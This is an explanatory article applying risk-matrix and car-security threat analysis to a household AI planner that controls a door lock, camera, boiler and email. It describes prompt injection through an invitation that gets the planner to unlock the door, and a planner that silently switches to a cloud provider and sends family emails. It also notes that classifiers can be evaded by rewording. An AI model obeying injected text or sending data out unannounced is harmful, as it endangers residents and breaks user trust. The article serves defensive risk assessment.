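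If equipment is scored 3 and knowledge 2, and the other estimates stay the same, the mean is 11 ÷ 6, or 1.83. This raises the risk to "very high", two levels above the published figure.

A second attacker also needs much less time to prepare. Breier and Hou (2026) write in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* that the first person to attack a car may need weeks or months, while a follower needs only the published procedure and the same equipment. If a computing graduate could repeat the bypass in a day, the mean would return to 2.5. In this case, Google had confirmed its fix more than six months before SafeBreach published. For other attacks, the family could record two preparation scores, one for discovering the attack and one for repeating it.

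### What the car standard does differently

The standard doesn't prescribe how to rate feasibility. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) sets out one of the standard's examples, which adds up scores for five factors and leaves out the victim's part. A higher total means a harder attack. The factors are weighted unequally, so preparation can add as many as 19 points but equipment only 9.

For the protected window, an attack scores 34 points: 17 for months of preparation, 6 for an expert, 7 for confidential knowledge and 4 for specialised equipment. A score of 25 or more counts as "very low" feasibility, so even a severe impact gives a risk of 2 out of 5. An attacker following published instructions might score only 3 points, for some expertise, which gives a risk of 5.

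Breier and Hou found similar variation when they rated four attacks on car electronics. One attack on the same equipment could receive any of the four feasibility ratings, depending on what was already public and who the attacker was. A family using the original scale would therefore still have to make most of the same guesses.

### Three paths through the house

*What's right with risk matrices?* (Talbot, 2017) recommends describing each risk by its consequence, asset, source and event. Unlike "someone hacks the door", these three descriptions are specific enough to score.

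- **Invitation to planner to lock:** A stranger sends an invitation that contains instructions. The planner reads it and unlocks the front door, and a burglar walks in.
- **Camera to hub to lock:** The family has added an automation that unlocks the door when the camera shows a familiar face. Someone takes over the camera and sends the hub an old picture of a resident, and the door opens.
- **Overload to cloud:** A stranger sends an email too long for the local model. The planner switches to the cloud provider without telling anyone, as the phone agent did in the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, and sends the family's emails and calendar with it.

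When an attack takes several steps, judging the whole attack tree at once is often unreliable, according to *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025). *Risk Assessment Graphs* scores each step separately. It adds the difficulties of the steps when an attacker must complete all of them, and uses the difficulty of the easiest route when several lead to the same place.

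To score an attack with several steps on the six-factor scale, the family can use the lowest score that any step receives on each factor. Averaging the steps would give the wrong answer. In the camera path, taking over the camera might score 1.67 and sending an old picture 2.67. The average is 2.17, so adding an easy second step would make the whole attack look easier than its first step alone.

The scores below are illustrative and assume a house with none of the relevant protections. The impact is critical in all three cases. The door is rated critical because the window is, and the overload is rated critical because emails are exposed.

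| Path | Equipment | Expertise | Window | Knowledge | Preparation | Victim's part | Mean | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.50 | Critical |
| Camera | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.67 | High |
| Overload | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 | Critical |

A long email and a burglar in the hall fall into the same risk category, though few families would consider them equally serious. They share it because the privacy scale does not depend on who receives the data. In the overload path, the data goes to a company with published terms, and the stranger who caused the leak receives none of it. If the family rates the impact of that leak as severe instead, its risk drops to "very high".

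### Comparing the fixes

The family can remove a permission, add a policy check or add an injection classifier. The scores are again illustrative.

| Path and fix | Mean | Risk | What the family loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation: remove the planner's access to the lock | None | Path closed | Nobody can open the door through the planner |
| Invitation: refuse if outside text is present, and require a PIN | 1.33 | High | Some genuine requests need a new conversation |
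| Invitation: classifier | 2.17 | Very high | An occasional harmless invitation |
| Camera: delete the automation | None | Path closed | Hands-free entry |
| Camera: require a PIN before every unlock command | 1.17 | Medium | Hands-free entry, though a phone still works |
| Camera: classifier | 1.67 | High | An occasional harmless message, with no benefit here |
| Overload: remove the cloud provider's key | None | Path closed | All cloud answers |
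| Overload: keep household data local by a fixed rule | 1.67 | High | Email and calendar answers while the local model is down |
| Overload: classifier | 2.67 | Critical | An occasional harmless message, with no benefit here |

The classifier detects instructions, so it helps with only one path. An old picture contains none, and an email can overload a model without containing any.

The scores make the policy checks look weaker than they are. If the only change on the invitation path is that an adult must type a PIN, the score for the victim's part drops from 2 to 0 and the mean becomes 13 ÷ 6, or 2.17, the same as for the classifier. Yet the PIN is the stronger defence, because an attacker can get past a classifier with better wording but can't supply the PIN that way. Averaging causes this error, because completely blocking an attack on one factor lowers the mean by at most half a point.

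The method also has no score for an attack that can't happen. Six zeros with a critical impact still give a "low" risk, so the table shows the removed permissions as closed paths.

Talbot ranks fixes by a hierarchy of controls, which puts eliminating a danger ahead of guarding against it. That order works for this family's lock, because the residents have keys and the plumber can have a door code. The family would lose more by removing the cloud provider's key, because they would no longer get answers to harmless questions about eggs. The fixed rule is the better choice there, even though it scores worse.

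### A harm with no attacker

On a freezing night, an adult says "turn the heating down", and the planner switches off the boiler. A burst pipe could cost more than $10,000, so the impact is critical.

The likelihood score means almost nothing here, because it would be the same whether the planner made this mistake once in ten requests or once in a million. An accident requires no equipment, expertise, private knowledge or preparation, so those four factors each score 3. The victim's part scores 2 because the request is routine, and the window of opportunity scores 1 because hard frosts are occasional. The mean is 2.5, which is rated "very likely".

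Car engineers assess accidental failures under a different standard, ISO 26262. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) explains that they rate severity, exposure (how often the dangerous situation arises) and controllability (whether a person can still prevent the harm). This suits the boiler much better, because an adult who is awake at home can notice the cold and switch the boiler back on, but nobody can while the household is away on a winter holiday.

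Exposure is still ambiguous. Krisper points out that it can mean how often a situation occurs or what share of the time it lasts, and the two can give different ratings. For example, a single two-week frost has a low frequency but a long duration.

*A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025) is another starting point. It ranks unsafe commands without assuming an attacker, using electric aircraft as its example. For a home, the list could include a command that the planner fails to send, such as one to lock the door.

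The family can also measure the missing number by disconnecting the boiler switch, having an adult make 50 heating requests in different words, and counting the mistakes. Even with no mistakes in 50 requests, the true mistake rate could be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) argues for numbers over words such as "significantly" because later evidence can show that a number was wrong.

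### A harm caused by a resident

One adult uses the camera history to find out when the other came home. This threat scores 3 on every factor. He already has a phone and a login, needs no preparation, and doesn't need her to do anything.

Every household with two adults would get this result, because the method measures how easy an act is, not whether anyone wants to do it. Impact is just as hard to rate. Revealing where a woman was last night may look like a moderate loss of privacy, but it could endanger her life if she is planning to leave a violent partner. She may be the only person who knows of this danger, while her partner may be the one filling in the table.

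The car standard has a similar gap. Breier and Hou say that analysts easily overlook a car's owner as an attacker, because the standard rates harm to road users and an attack on one's own car seems out of scope. Two of the standard's three example approaches to rating feasibility also give "very low" to any attack that needs physical access. They would give that rating to an attack by a man standing at the hub in his own hall, while the points system would rate it "high".

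Separate accounts and a log that both adults can read help more than any of the three fixes, but their place in the plan should depend on her safety, not a score.

### Are risk matrices worth using?

Some of these faults are specific to this method, but others affect risk matrices in general. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed mathematically that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%. Very different risks can share a category, as the burglar and the long email do. A matrix can also lead to worse decisions than chance when frequent harms are mild and rare ones are serious, as with a planner that often picks the wrong lamp and very rarely opens the door.

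One of the 24 problems Krisper lists is that the numbers on such scales only show order, so adding or averaging them has no clear meaning. For example, the step from a laptop to a server changes the mean by as much as the step from an email address to a password, but nobody has shown that the two steps are equal.

Krisper also repeats an example from Cox about two fuel leaks. One loses an ounce five times an hour, and the other loses ten pounds once a week. A US military risk matrix would rank the weekly leak higher, although the hourly leak loses 52.5 pounds a week. He recommends estimating real quantities with their uncertainty instead of using a matrix.

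Talbot replies that most of these flaws matter only when people use a matrix alone. He sees a matrix as a way to start a discussion and sort risks roughly, and thinks it rarely matters whether a risk is third or fourth on the list. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested Cox's warning on Canadian data about 12 infections from blood transfusions. The "low" category covered risks that differed a thousandfold. But the researchers found a clear ranking error only after they added invented data points, partly because the real data included no high risks. They conclude that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them.

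Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, ran two online experiments with 2,699 participants and found that matrices were not always better than plain text at helping people understand risks. It helped when the labels showed how steeply the scale rose, for example 1, 5, 25 instead of 1, 2, 3.

Some security agencies have moved away from scores. According to *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), US federal civilian agencies now decide which software flaws to fix first mainly by using decision trees. These trees lead from a few judgements to an action without averaging the judgements.

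For this family, the matrix is useful mainly because both adults have to say why they chose each score. They can also change each score by one point to see whether the category changes. If it does, as with the protected window, they shouldn't rely on the category.

### The family's priority list

This order puts danger to people ahead of loss of data. It also favours fixes that close a path or cover several at once.

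1. Remove the planner's ability to unlock the door. This takes a few minutes and closes the invitation path. A family that wants to keep the function needs the full front-door policy, including the PIN.
2. Take the boiler switch away from the planner and make sure the boiler's own frost protection always has power. This harm needs no attacker.
3. Delete any automation that unlocks the door because of a camera image. Then require a PIN for every remaining unlock command, just before the hub sends it.
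4. Give each adult a separate account and a log that both can read. If one adult is afraid of the other, her safety plan comes before everything on this list.
5. Stop the fallback from sending household data to the cloud, and test the rule with an email that is far too long.
6. Set up broker logins and topic permissions, and move the camera and vacuum to a separate network.
7. Add a classifier if the planner still reads email. It can reduce false summaries and other harms that the policy check doesn't cover.

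The family may decide to accept what remains. It should write down the reason, because the reason can stop being true.

### When to assess the house again

*Cyber Risk Assessment for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) reports NIST's concern that old information can invalidate an assessment. Several events should prompt the family to review its threat table.

| Event | What to check |
|---|---|
| An adult adds a device, tool, plug-in or automation | Which new actions can the planner or the hub now take? |
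| The planner gets a different model or cloud provider | Who receives the data, and do the protections still work? |
| Someone moves in or out, or the cleaner's job ends | Who still has codes, accounts and calendar access? |
| Someone publishes an attack on the same assistant, hub or lock | How much less expertise and preparation does an attacker need? |
| The planner does something nobody wanted, even if it was harmless | Could the same mistake affect the door or the boiler? |
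| A maker stops providing security updates | Should the family disconnect or replace the device? |

The family won't notice every change, so it also needs fixed dates for reviewing the ranking. For example, Google fixed the later bypass on its own servers, so users had no app update to install (The Hacker News, 2026). Early autumn is a good time, before a mistake with the boiler can freeze the pipes, and so is the week before a summer holiday, when the house is about to be empty.
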